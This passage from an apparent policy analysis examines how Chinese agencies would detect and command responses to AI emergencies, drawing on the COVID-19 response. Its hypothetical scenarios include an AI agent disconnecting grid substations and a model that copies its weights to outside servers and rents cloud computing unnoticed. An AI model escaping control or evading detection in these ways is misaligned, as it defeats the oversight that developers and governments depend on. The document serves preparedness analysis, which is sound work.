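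The developer might also skip the governments and contact the cloud company directly, as Calif did when it told Tencent about the flaw in WeChat, and that could well be faster. The official channel would still matter if the company ignored the message, or if the copies had spread to so many companies that only the state could deal with all of them.

### A warning from Beijing

If a Chinese model escaped onto American servers, the developer, the CAC or MIIT would probably know before the foreign ministry or He Lifeng did. No published rule appears to let any of those three warn a foreign government on their own authority.

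Chinese officials would have reasons to hesitate before sending a warning. They would be admitting that a Chinese company had lost control of its product, and they might reveal a software flaw that the Ministry of State Security wanted to keep secret. Before sending it, they would most likely ask a senior leader for permission, perhaps Cai Qi or Xi himself, and agree on the wording with several agencies. Meanwhile, the model could be copying itself to more American servers, and the official at China's end of the channel might not yet know that anything had happened.

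## How China set up command of the COVID-19 response

COVID-19 is the best-documented recent case in China of an emergency becoming too large for the ministry handling it. A hospital in Wuhan reported unexplained pneumonia on 27 December 2019, and for more than three weeks the health authorities managed the outbreak mostly by themselves. Then, within eight days, the central government closed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million people, and set up three new bodies to run the response.

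### From the first reports to the lockdown

Zhang Jixian, the doctor behind the first report, had found three members of one family with the same pneumonia and concluded that it was probably infectious. Her hospital told the district's disease control centre. On the same day, a genomics company phoned another Wuhan hospital to say that one of its patients had a new coronavirus, according to the Congressional Research Service's chronology *COVID-19 and China*.

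During the SARS epidemic of 2002–2003, the Chinese government took more than two months to inform the World Health Organization (WHO). It then built an online system for hospitals to report infectious diseases directly to the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC), so that news would reach Beijing quickly and local officials could not hold it back.

Early reports in Wuhan mostly bypassed the online system. On the afternoon of 30 December, the city's health commission gave hospitals 50 minutes to email it their figures for unexplained pneumonia. It alerted Beijing the next day. The email order put city officials between the hospitals and Beijing, which the online system was designed to avoid, though some hospitals may still have used that system.

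The table combines the American chronology with the Chinese government's own, which comes from *Fighting Covid-19 China in Action*, a 2020 white paper by the State Council Information Office. The second column shows the number of days since the first hospital report.

| Date | Day | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December | 0 | A Wuhan hospital reports the family's pneumonia to the district |
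| 30 December | 3 | Wuhan's health commission orders hospitals to email it their cases |
| 31 December | 4 | The National Health Commission sends officials and experts to Wuhan |
| 1 January | 5 | The National Health Commission forms its own leading group; Wuhan closes the seafood market linked to many cases |
| 7 January | 11 | Xi Jinping gives instructions to the Politburo Standing Committee, according to later official accounts |
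| 8 January | 12 | Government experts identify a new coronavirus as the probable cause |
| 14 January | 18 | The National Health Commission tells all provinces to prepare |
| 19 January | 23 | A high-level expert team concludes that the virus spreads between people |
| 20 January | 24 | Xi issues a public instruction; **the joint mechanism meets** |
| 22 January | 26 | Xi orders tight controls on leaving Wuhan and Hubei |
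| 23 January | 27 | Wuhan closes its airport, railway stations and public transport |
| 25 January | 29 | The Politburo Standing Committee decides to create a leading group and a guidance group |
| 26 January | 30 | **The leading group meets** |
| 27 January | 31 | **The guidance group arrives in Wuhan** |

Local officials spent much of this time restricting information about the outbreak. On 1 January the Wuhan police announced that they had dealt with eight people for "spreading rumors", and two days later they reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned former classmates about the disease. The provincial health commission reportedly told genomics companies to stop testing samples from Wuhan and destroy the ones they had.

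Wuhan's health commission published no updates from 6 to 10 January, while the city's legislature was meeting. During the provincial legislature's meeting, from 12 to 17 January, the commission published daily updates but reported no new infections until the meeting had closed. The official total fell from 59 to 41. A change in what was counted may explain part of that drop, because the first figure included all unexplained pneumonia and the second included only cases attributed to the new virus.

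The National Health Commission's leading group met every day from 1 January, according to Xinhua's *China publishes timeline on COVID-19 information sharing, int'l cooperation* (2020). The commission wrote treatment guidelines, organised laboratory tests and sent seven inspection teams to the provinces. On 14 January it warned of a major public health event in a closed conference call, according to the Lowy Institute's *Timeline of China’s COVID-19 Response*. A health ministry can do all of this alone, but closing railways and keeping people in their homes required other ministries and local governments, which the commission could not give orders to under the rule of rank.

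A less familiar body, the National Patriotic Health Campaign Commission, also acted on 14 January, telling provinces to clean up markets and control rats. The commission brings together ministries, Party departments and the military. Vice Premier Sun Chunlan headed it, and its office was inside the National Health Commission. The University of Glasgow's *China’s Mid-January 2020 ‘Patriotic Health Campaign’* notes that the commission's order did not mention the coronavirus, though a health official later described the campaign as part of the response. The episode suggests that an existing committee can send orders across the country before leaders publicly admit to an emergency, but cleaning markets was a weak measure against a virus that was already spreading between people.

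### Emergency levels and the order to close Wuhan

China's emergency plan for public health required a Level I response, the highest, as soon as a SARS-like virus spread or an unidentified epidemic reached several provinces. Chen (2020), in *Politics of China's Crisis Management Against COVID-19*, finds that provinces activated it late, between 23 and 25 January. Four provinces had confirmed cases by 20 January, so the delay was at least three days under the second condition and probably longer under the first. Hubei had by far the most cases but activated Level I on 24 January, a day after Zhejiang, Guangdong and Hunan.

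Level I put provincial governments in charge of coordinating the response. It did not by itself create a national command; Beijing formed the three bodies through separate political decisions.

The lockdown of Wuhan, the most drastic order of the month, came before two of these bodies existed. Xi ordered the restrictions on 22 January, and at about 2 a.m. the next day a command centre under Wuhan's mayor announced that the city would close at 10 a.m. The transport ministry stopped passenger services into Wuhan that afternoon. The leading group first met on 26 January. In an AI emergency, Xi could likewise personally order a data centre or a region to be cut off before a formal headquarters is set up.

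### The joint mechanism, the leading group and the guidance group

| Body | Who led it | Who else took part | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint prevention and control mechanism (联防联控机制) | The National Health Commission as lead agency, under Vice Premier Sun Chunlan | 32 agencies, mostly ministries | Coordinate supplies; issue national guidelines |
| Central leading group (中央应对疫情工作领导小组) | Premier Li Keqiang, with Wang Huning as deputy | Seven other senior officials | Direct ministries and provinces |
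| Central guidance group (中央指导组) | Sun Chunlan | Officials from Beijing, including Chen Yixin | Supervise Hubei and Wuhan on the spot |

The joint mechanism belonged to the State Council, and one ministry coordinated others of the same rank. Its members ran task forces on areas including medical supplies, logistics and research. The mechanism handled practical problems well. According to the white paper, its coordination raised the supply of medical masks above Hubei's needs by 5 February, and of protective suits by 11 February. It was still issuing national guidelines in May, after the first crisis had passed.

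The leading group had much more political authority because it worked directly under the Politburo Standing Committee. As premier, Li could give orders to the ministries. Wang handled Party affairs, and Chen argues that Wang's role was to secure the Party's control over the state bodies in the response. Both men attended the group's meeting on 4 February, according to the State Council's *Leading virus control group presses for more control efforts* (2020).

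State media named seven other members when the group first met: Sun Chunlan, the foreign minister, the police minister, the Party's propaganda chief, the State Council's secretary-general, Ding Xuexiang and Cai Qi. The head of the National Health Commission was not among them. The commission knew most about the disease and still led daily coordination, but the people directing it were mostly responsible for politics, security and publicity. The CAC could well end up in the same position in an AI emergency.

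Of the members listed, Cai was then the Party secretary of Beijing and now oversees the cyberspace system, while Ding ran the Party's General Office and now chairs the science and technology commission. Either would bring experience of a national crisis command to an AI emergency.

The guidance group stayed in Hubei for three months. Under its direction, Wuhan began moving confirmed and suspected patients, people with fevers and close contacts into designated facilities on 2 February. The next day the group sent in 22 emergency medical teams and ordered the building of temporary hospitals. Hubei's own headquarters, led by the provincial Party secretary and the governor, carried out Beijing's instructions.

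The group's deputy head from February was Chen Yixin, who became minister of state security in 2022 and wrote the 2026 article on AI risks. Chen had run Wuhan and was at the time a senior official in the Party body that oversees the police and courts. On 13 February, Beijing replaced the Party secretaries of Hubei and Wuhan with officials who also had police or court experience. By then the leadership evidently saw the epidemic partly as a problem of public order. This is some evidence that security officials would gain influence in an AI emergency, even one that began as a technical failure.

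None of the three bodies could command the armed forces, which take orders only from the Central Military Commission. Xi chairs that commission and approved sending 1,400 military medical staff on 2 February and 2,600 more on 13 February. If the response to an AI attack needed the military's cyber units, that request would also have to go to Xi.

### Causes of the delay

The WHO set up the inquiry that produced the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *Second report* (2021). According to The Journal (2021), the panel found that officials could have acted faster on the early signs and that a "largely hidden epidemic" helped the virus spread around the world. The Week's *Independent panel slams China and WHO over Covid-19 response* reports that the panel criticised both national and local health authorities for not applying public health measures more forcefully.

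More than 5,500 people in Hubei whose infections doctors eventually confirmed may have fallen ill before 20 January, according to a later study covered in Sixth Tone's *105 People Were Infected With COVID-19 by Dec. 31, Study Says*. The province had reported 270 cases by that date. Not all of the gap was concealment, because tests were scarce and some of these people would not yet have seen a doctor.

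*Investigating the barriers and enablers to outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, a research plan in a peer-reviewed journal, distinguishes a country's ability to detect an outbreak and report it to the national level from its willingness to tell other countries. In Wuhan, willingness to report was already a problem within China. Three explanations for the delay seem plausible, and they probably reinforced each other.

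**Local officials had little incentive to report bad news.** Chen writes that they have little say in how the state handles a crisis but bear full responsibility for the result. An official who raised a false alarm before the annual political meetings could have damaged their career, while one who waited could hope the problem would pass. Hospital staff faced the same pressure. On 2 January a senior official at Wuhan Central Hospital rebuked Ai Fen, the head of its emergency department, for sharing a test result and told her not to discuss the disease even with her husband.

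**Rules on who may disclose.** Wuhan's mayor, Zhou Xianwang, admitted on national television on 27 January that the city had not released information in time. He blamed the infectious disease law, under which the city needed permission from higher authorities. Zhou had an obvious interest in blaming the law, but the National Health Commission had reportedly told institutions on 3 January not to publish anything about the disease. The need for permission cannot fully explain the delay, because the city had released case numbers on 31 December and on 3 and 5 January.

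**Scientific uncertainty.** The first laboratory report that circulated among doctors wrongly identified the virus as SARS. According to *Comparing the Scope and Efficacy of COVID-19 Response Strategies in 16 Countries*, Wang Guangfa, one of the experts sent by the central government, announced around 11 January that the spread was "controlled". Three days later, the National Health Commission told provinces that it still did not know how easily the virus passed between people.

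Uncertainty is a fair explanation for the first week or so, but a less convincing one after that. Medical staff had started to fall ill in December, which was strong evidence that patients were passing the virus on. Wuhan began screening all fever patients in its larger hospitals only on 16 January, and its official case count then rose from 41 to 198 in four days. Some of the uncertainty seems to have lasted because officials were not looking hard enough or not passing on what hospitals already knew.

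The Congressional Research Service finds that it is still unclear who decided to withhold information. But the National Health Commission had people in Wuhan from 31 December, so the failure was not simply that Beijing was unaware of the outbreak. The commission's first expert teams did not establish how dangerous the disease was, and its reports led to no visible national response until 20 January.

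### The Chinese government's account

The government's white paper describes the first three weeks very differently, as a "swift response", and gives a long list of meetings, guidelines and calls to the WHO. It presents Xi as personally in command and says China released information promptly and openly. CGTN's *Highlights* (2020), a summary from the state broadcaster, calls the "centralized and efficient command system" a strong guarantee of victory.

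The account is more convincing for the period after 20 January. By the government's figures, China contained the rise in infections in little more than a month and cut new domestic cases to fewer than ten a day in about two months. A joint WHO mission of Chinese and foreign experts concluded in February that the measures had delayed, and possibly prevented, hundreds of thousands of infections.

The claim about 7 January is harder to assess. News reports at the time did not list the epidemic among the topics of that day's Standing Committee meeting, and the Party first published Xi's statement about his instructions on 15 February. Xi may well have given them, since state media often leave things out. If so, the leadership knew of the danger 13 days before the public response began, which weakens the argument that the delay was mainly Wuhan's fault. Xi blamed local officials for not carrying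 out central orders, but in mid-February he also called for fixing weaknesses in the national system for public health emergencies.

### What would carry over to an AI emergency

Late escalation followed by fast central command is the part of this history most likely to repeat. China set up the joint mechanism 24 days after the first hospital report and had all three bodies working only seven days later. The response to SARS also began with a long local delay. Leaders hear about earthquakes sooner because everyone can see the damage, and they would probably hear about a blackout caused by an AI system almost as fast. An escaped model quietly renting servers would be more like Wuhan in early January, when a few specialists were worried but nobody senior wanted to raise the alarm.

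The incentives would also be similar. A provincial official might not want to report that a prized local AI company had lost control of its model, especially just before a Party meeting. Companies would have their own reasons to delay reporting. The deadlines for reporting cybersecurity incidents would not help until someone decided the incident was serious enough to report.

The most important difference between COVID-19 and an AI emergency is speed. WannaCry spread across China within two days, and a capable model could copy itself faster. Even the quick part of the COVID-19 response, the week from 20 to 27 January, would be too slow. The closure of Wuhan is a better precedent because it took effect within about a day and a half of Xi's order. But that order came on day 26, and an AI emergency would need a similar decision within hours of the first report.

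Private companies would also control more of the evidence in an AI emergency than they did in Wuhan. Genomics firms were among the first to see the new virus, but any hospital with a patient could send a sample to another laboratory, and at least four Chinese organisations had sequenced the virus by 7 January. When a team at Fudan University in Shanghai published the sequence on 11 January, other Chinese teams released theirs the same day. The authorities closed the Fudan team's laboratory for "rectification" on 12 January, but the sequence was already public. The developer of a closed AI model may hold the only copies of the weights and activity logs, in which case an outside expert who suspected a loss of control could not simply test another copy.

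Doctors also had ways to identify cases. Pneumonia of unknown cause was already a reporting category, test kits existed by 10 January, and the National Health Commission issued its first guidelines for diagnosing the new disease on 15 January. It had revised them three times by 27 January. Officials have no tested definition of a loss of control over an AI model, so they could spend the first hours arguing about whether a strange log entry counts as one. Even a rough definition would help. For example, the CAC could require developers to report immediately whenever a model runs on servers they did not authorise. A duty officer could check this without first deciding how dangerous the model was.

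## Three AI emergencies traced through the system

The three scenarios below are hypothetical, and no Chinese agency is publicly known to have faced anything like them. Each step is based on a published rule or on what agencies did in an earlier case, except where neither exists and the step is a guess.

### An AI-run attack on a power grid

In the earlier example, the reporting deadlines for an attack on a power grid run out at 03:30. By then the National Energy Administration has told the CAC and the police ministry (MPS) that an AI agent is loose in a grid company's control network. Suppose the company is in Inner Mongolia, and at 03:40 the agent starts disconnecting substations. By 04:00 the city of Baotou has no power.

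The first person with a clear right to give orders is probably an engineer in the grid's dispatch centre, the control room that balances supply and demand. The power industry's cybersecurity rules give dispatch centres "unified command" (统一指挥) over the emergency handling of control systems in their area, including those of substations and the grid-connected parts of power plants. Ministries usually get only the weaker power to "coordinate". The engineer could presumably order a substation to disconnect its control system from the network without asking anyone in Beijing. But this authority would not cover the cloud company whose servers the agent was using.

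The same rules might let the police and the energy regulator detect a problem before anyone reports it. Operators of critical infrastructure must keep staff on duty around the clock and link their monitoring platforms to those of the regulator and the police. The clause does not mention the CAC. Power companies must also tell the regulator about any hazard that could have a large effect on the industry's cybersecurity, so the grid company would have had a duty to report the agent before the power went out.

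A second national plan applies to large blackouts. It puts the National Energy Administration in charge of the general response and lets the State Council form a leading group "if necessary", according to the State Council's *China issues emergency plan for massive blackouts* (2015). The energy administration belongs to the state planner's system and ranks below a full ministry, so it would be poorly placed to settle a dispute between the CAC and the MPS.

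The regional government would run the response on the ground. In an older version of Inner Mongolia's blackout plan, a vice-chair of the region commands, and the deputies include the heads of two grid companies and two offices of the energy regulator. The regional industry department handles daily coordination. The plan lists the cyberspace office only under the Party's propaganda department, to help manage news and public opinion. That version seems to predate the 2018 government reorganisation, and the region has since revised it, so the cyberspace office may now also have a technical role. The Baotou municipal government's *包头市大面积停电事件应急预案（2025年版）* (2025) follows the revised version. In the two most serious grades of blackout, the region reports to the State Council and organises the response as the central government requires.

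By 04:00, the regional vice-chair would be restoring power under the blackout plan, and the police would be opening a criminal case. The CAC's emergency office would probably coordinate the hunt for the agent at first, under the cybersecurity plan, because the event reached Beijing as a cybersecurity incident. MIIT is not on the list for the 03:30 notice and might join only when someone needed a telecoms or cloud company to act. None of the four central bodies could give the others orders. If investigators found that a criminal group had chosen the target, the MPS would have a good argument for taking over the hunt.

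Whether to cut Inner Mongolia's internet connections is the disagreement most likely to bring in the top leaders. A cut might stop whoever is directing the agent, but it would also hinder hospitals and repair crews, and the police might want the connection left open to trace it. MIIT would need the State Council's approval to cut off a region, so the question would go to the premier or a vice-premier anyway. The blackout plan already provides for a leading group at that level. Because a city-wide blackout would be obvious, Beijing could plausibly have a national headquarters running by the morning, much faster than in January 2020.

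The national emergency plan is fairly clear about who informs the public. In a major emergency, the province or the lead central department releases information. Once Beijing takes over, the information comes from either the national headquarters or the Party's propaganda department together with the lead department. The first press conference should normally take place within 24 hours. At night and in places that ordinary alerts do not reach, officials are supposed to warn people with gongs, whistles and door-to-door visits, which could be useful in a city with no electricity.

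### An escaped model that has done no damage yet

Suppose engineers at a developer in Hangzhou discover on Monday that a model they were testing copied its weights to outside servers over the weekend. The copies are now renting computing power from three Chinese cloud companies and one foreign one, with the bills paid and no systems disrupted.

The engineers know because they can read their own logs, but the cloud companies see four ordinary customers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the authorities and cloud companies work together to watch for models copying themselves, but no public rule appears to require it. In December 2024, 17 Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, promised to test their models throughout their life and to deal with risks promptly. The promise covers a company's own conduct and, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, doesn't commit the company to call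 the government.

The state-backed alliance that organised those promises also published advice after the OpenClaw scare. It told organisations to monitor agents for abnormal behaviour in real time, and to shut down and trace any risk they found. This is good advice, but a company has to know where its agent is running to follow it.

It is debatable whether the developer has to report the escape to anyone. MIIT's plan for data incidents is the closest fit. If the company reported the escape under that plan and the local regulator judged it to be major, MIIT would get a phone call within ten minutes. But the developer could spend a few days counting the copies before calling anyone, and that would seem responsible to people inside the company.

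No single body has an explicit power to shut the copies down:

- The developer can turn off its own machines, and the CAC can take its public chatbot offline, but neither step touches the copies.
- The police need a suspected crime, and it is unclear who would be the suspect.
- The Ministry of State Security (MSS) needs a link to espionage.
- MIIT can ask the cloud companies to suspend the accounts, but the Cybersecurity Law's clause on containing incidents applies once an incident has occurred.

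A less obvious route is the national emergency plan, which lets governments from county level upwards issue a warning when an accident is imminent or has become more likely and, if necessary, lawfully suspend business, production or transport as a precaution. On paper, a city could use this power to stop a data centre before the model hurt anyone, but the drafters were presumably thinking of floods and chemical leaks. Few mayors would want to switch off servers that banks depend on because a local company was worried about its software. The copies of the model would also be spread over several cities with different mayors.

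In practice, MIIT would probably call the three Chinese cloud companies and give them the developer's list of accounts, and the companies would probably comply. For the fourth company, Beijing would have to ask a foreign government for help or hope that the developer had already called the company.

An escape fits the category of digital accidents that the national plan assigns to the CAC, so the CAC should take over coordination once officials accept that they have an emergency. Getting them to accept it is the hard part. Asia Society argues that formal negotiators matter less than the officials who can make frontier AI understandable to Xi and shape how he judges its risks. A scientist at a testing institute may understand the danger but have no way of reaching Cai Qi. People in Wuhan were already ill, and it still took 24 days for Xi to issue a public instruction. The response to an escaped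 model with no victims could take longer, unless someone with access to the leadership took the escape seriously at once.

The public might not be told. The national plan requires prompt disclosure after an emergency, but officials could say that none had occurred. Silence might prevent a panic, but other cloud companies would then have no reason to check their new customers.

### A pathogen made with AI's help

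Suppose a small group follows a chatbot's advice to make a dangerous virus and releases it in a large city. A hospital doctor would most likely notice the outbreak first, as in 2019. The hospital would have a clear duty to report the cases, and the National Health Commission would coordinate the medical response, as it did then.

The MPS would join as the lead on crime and terrorism if there were signs that the outbreak was deliberate, such as patients with no plausible natural source in common or a viral genetic sequence that looked altered. Having two lead agencies would probably cause less trouble here than in the blackout, since doctors can treat patients while detectives look for the laboratory. The agencies could still clash over who controls samples or how much to tell the public about suspects.

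The top leadership would probably step in as soon as the police suspected an attack, or once cases appeared in several provinces. The 2021 Biosecurity Law makes the Party's central national security body responsible for biosecurity decisions. It also sets up a coordination mechanism that includes the health, agriculture, science and foreign ministries, as well as military bodies. A leading group like the one formed in January 2020 could work alongside this mechanism.

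Responders could do all of this well and still not notice that AI was involved. Genetic sequencing may show that someone altered a virus, but not that a chatbot explained how. That evidence would be on the suspects' devices or in the provider's records. Police could demand records from a Chinese provider, but the provider might be American. If the group had downloaded an open-weight model, the only copy of the conversation might be on a laptop they had discarded. Detectives would be looking for equipment, suppliers and accomplices. Unless someone told them to ask about AI, they might treat a chatbot as they would a search engine or a textbook.

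Missing it would leave the model available to other groups. Doctors might also learn from the conversations what the group had been trying to make, and so which tests and treatments to try first.

The AI provider could in principle notice before anyone fell ill. Zhang and colleagues point out that OpenAI has monitored its services to find and stop scams, influence campaigns and malware. In China, the CAC's 2023 measures on generative AI require a provider that finds a user doing something illegal to take action, keep the records and report to the "relevant" authorities. This duty starts only when the provider recognises the activity as illegal, and a careful group would split its questions into harmless-looking pieces.

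Earlier testing could also help investigators. The frontier risk framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI sets a red line at "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents" and prescribes tests for it. If most developers ran such tests and shared the results, the police and the CAC could at least narrow down which models might have helped.

### The three cases side by side

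The answers in the table are judgements from the three scenarios, and "confidence" covers each column as a whole.

| | AI-run attack on a power grid | Escaped model, no damage yet | Pathogen made with AI's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to detect | Grid company engineers; the police and energy regulator may see the same alarms | The developer's engineers, or someone abroad | A hospital doctor; possibly the AI provider earlier |
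| Duty to report | Clear | Open to dispute | Clear for hospitals; for the AI provider, only if it finds illegal use |
| Likely lead agency | CAC for the intruder; the region and energy regulator for restoring power | MIIT at first, then the CAC | National Health Commission, with the MPS on the criminal case |
| Body able to shut systems down | Dispatch centre for grid systems; cloud companies, on an official order, for the agent | Cloud companies, probably at MIIT's request | CAC for a public chatbot; nobody for downloaded copies |
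| Body that informs the public | Regional government, then a national headquarters | Probably nobody until there is damage | Health authorities and the province, then a national headquarters |
| Point at which the top leadership takes over | Within hours of the blackout | When the copies do visible damage, or when someone persuades a senior leader | When police suspect an attack or several provinces have cases |
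| Confidence in the answer | Medium | Low | High for the health response, low for the AI part |

### Fragmented authority

Chinese agencies cannot give each other orders, and political scientists have argued for decades about how much this matters. Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg gave the best-known account in 1988. According to Brødsgaard, who traces the idea's later history, they called the system "fragmented authoritarianism" because a strong party-state holds it together while many forces pull it apart.

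*Bureaucracy, Politics, and Decision Making in Post-Mao China* (Lieberthal and Lampton 1992) sets out the model and tests how widely it applies. The model's central claim is that authority is fragmented below the very top. A large project often needs the agreement of several bodies of equal rank, and each can effectively block it. These bodies therefore bargain, usually over money and other resources.

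The economic reforms of the 1980s made this worse, according to the model. Local governments and agencies gained their own funds, which let them care less about what Beijing wanted. Leaders also became less inclined to purge or demote officials whose proposals lost, so officials argued harder for theirs.

The grid scenario fits this picture quite well, since it involves four central bodies and none is in charge, but there are good reasons not to apply the model too directly. Its evidence came mostly from economic agencies and large investment projects. Scholars had too little access to the police or intelligence services to say much about how they worked, and those are two of the bodies that matter most in an AI attack. Bargaining also seemed much weaker in education, personnel and the military. Lieberthal concluded that bargaining needs tangible resources to argue over and policies loose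 enough to allow a deal. During a blackout at 04:00, agencies would have few resources to bargain over and little time to do so.

Lieberthal also found that no institutional rule seriously limited what the top leaders could decide as a group, though officials below them complied less when the leaders looked hesitant or divided. Under this model, fragmentation should matter a great deal until senior leaders step in, and fairly little afterwards if they agree with each other.

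Two studies in the 1992 book seem especially relevant to AI. Melanie Manion studied a policy for retiring older officials and found that the people carrying it out treated a vague policy as if there were no policy. The national emergency plan requires "relevant departments" to monitor AI security without naming any, and Manion's finding suggests that some departments will do nothing. Paul Schroeder studied relations between Wuhan and Hubei province in the 1980s, after Beijing had changed the city's budgetary status without making clear who had authority over what. As a result, the city and province bargained constantly. If an escaped model were running in several provinces, officials would face a similar question about authority and have far less time to settle it.

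Later researchers, including Andrew Mertha and Pierre Landry, developed the idea further. *Chinese Politics as Fragmented Authoritarianism*, a 2017 volume edited by Brødsgaard, applies it to earthquakes, energy and the environment, and argues that bargaining among agencies is still central to how China is governed. Earthquakes and energy are closer to an AI emergency than most topics in this literature.

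### Centralised command under Party commissions

The opposing view is that Xi has fixed much of this. CSIS's *Xi’s Signature Governance Innovation* says that China's sprawling bureaucracy and entrenched interests often blocked or weakened new initiatives before he took power, and it presents leading groups as his main answer. In 2018 the Party turned several of the most important groups, including the one for cyberspace, into permanent commissions. Sheehan notes that all the ministries on his chart of AI agencies now report up to a Party commission.

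Tsai and Zhou (2019) take a middle position in *Integrated Fragmentation and the Role of Leading Small Groups in Chinese Politics*. They argue that departments keep their separate interests, but that leading groups combine these interests so that superiors can make sure their policies are carried out. Tsai (2026) argues in *Reshaping the State* that the growing role of these groups under Xi has moved decision-making closer to this "integrated fragmentation", a term Tsai takes from Brødsgaard.

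Having such a group does not guarantee that agencies will coordinate. Jiying Jiang's *Leading Small Groups, Agency Coordination, and Policy Making in China* (2023) studied 26 groups formed under the State Council between 2004 and 2015. It measured whether membership led agencies to make more policy jointly, and found that some groups coordinated much better than others. These groups predated the 2018 commissions and belonged to the government rather than the Party, and making policy jointly is slower work than responding to an intrusion. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that agencies will cooperate in an emergency just because they belong to the same group.

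Leading groups long predate Xi's leadership. In a 1992 book, Carol Lee Hamrin described them as a very concentrated form of central power, held together by personal ties among leaders who had often known each other for decades. If that is still true, the speed of the response to an AI emergency could depend partly on how well Cai Qi gets on with Zhang Guoqing, which outsiders have no good way of knowing.

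The commissions have probably centralised each field more than they have centralised AI. Asia Society calls China's AI governance "fragmented by design" and thinks the agencies' overlapping agendas check one another. An AI emergency touching cyberspace, science and policing would still involve several chains of command, each now stronger. The advantage is that any disagreement would be among a few people who can meet in one room.

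COVID-19 is the best test so far, and it supports both sides. The cyberspace commission and several others had existed for more than a year when the outbreak began, yet the warning still took weeks to produce a national response. Health had no comparable commission, so the delay is not quite a fair test of the commissions. But once Xi and the Standing Committee acted, the ministries and provinces complied quickly, as the centralisers would expect.

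### Whether overlap helps or harms

Overlap can help because several agencies watching for danger are less likely to miss it than one. Suppose three agencies each have a 30% chance of spotting an escaped model within a day. If they look independently, the chance that at least one spots it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. But if all three are waiting for the same phone call from the developer, which has a 30% chance of coming, the chance stays at 30%. So the benefit depends almost entirely on whether the agencies have separate sources.

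Having several observers partly helps with detection in the grid scenario, because the company, the energy regulator and the police can all see monitoring data, and a failing substation is hard to hide. It helps more in an outbreak, since any hospital can notice it and several laboratories can sequence the virus. The OpenClaw case also gives some evidence that it helps, because MIIT published its warning nearly five weeks before CNCERT did. It would help little with the escaped model, because the CAC, MIIT, the police and the MSS could all be watching and none of them would see inside the developer's servers. Giving one of them access to the logs would change that, but merging them into one agency would not.

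China's armed forces may also be watching commercial AI development. Since 2018, a science commission under the Central Military Commission has run "rapid response groups" in cities including Shenzhen, Chongqing and Xi'an, according to Asia Society. The groups track commercial breakthroughs and report them to the military. Because they are looking for technology the military could use, they might be slow to recognise a model that is too dangerous for anyone to use.

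On balance, overlap probably helps detection a little, even though each agency may assume that another one is responsible.

Escalation is harder to judge. Several routes to the top make it harder for one official to hide bad news and let leaders compare accounts. Nina Halpern's chapter in the 1992 book describes a similar arrangement in the 1980s, when Premier Zhao Ziyang set up research institutes that competed with the ministries to persuade him. He became less dependent on the ministries for information, and they had to think harder about the wider effects of their proposals. The institutes lost much of their influence after Zhao lost power in 1989, so a rival source of advice is most useful when a powerful person wants to hear from it. The institutes also had months to make their case, while an agency reporting an escaped model might have an afternoon.

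The worst delays in Wuhan came mainly from reluctance to pass on bad news, not from rivalry between ministries. Older research on China had also found that local governments kept information from reaching higher levels. The national emergency plan now forbids officials to suppress or obstruct urgent reports, which suggests that its drafters still saw this as a problem.

Centralisation could even make escalation worse. If officials in the 1980s spoke up partly because losing an argument had become less dangerous, stricter discipline may reduce both bargaining and candour. Barry Naughton argues in the 1992 book that China's central planners before the reforms were less powerful than they looked because they lacked information and skills. A national headquarters that can order anything is of limited use if it learns about the model only on day 24. The separate reporting routes therefore seem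 worth keeping, even if the leaders sometimes receive three versions of the same event.

Fragmentation does the most harm to coordination, mainly in the hours before a senior leader takes charge. The harm would be modest in the outbreak, because the health authorities and the police have different jobs and everyone knows who treats the sick. It could be serious in the blackout, where the dispatch centre, the region, the CAC and the police might each act correctly under their own rules and still get in each other's way. An AI agent could use those hours to reach a second province, whereas a few hours of poor coordination would matter little in a two-week flood.

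In the escaped-model case, the agencies' rivalry might hardly come up, since most of them would not know there was anything to coordinate. If they did find out early, the lack of an agreed lead would do more harm than in either of the other cases. The cloud companies would need one list of accounts and one time to suspend them all, because a copy that survived on a single server could start again. If three agencies phoned the companies separately over an afternoon, they could alert the model before they stopped it.
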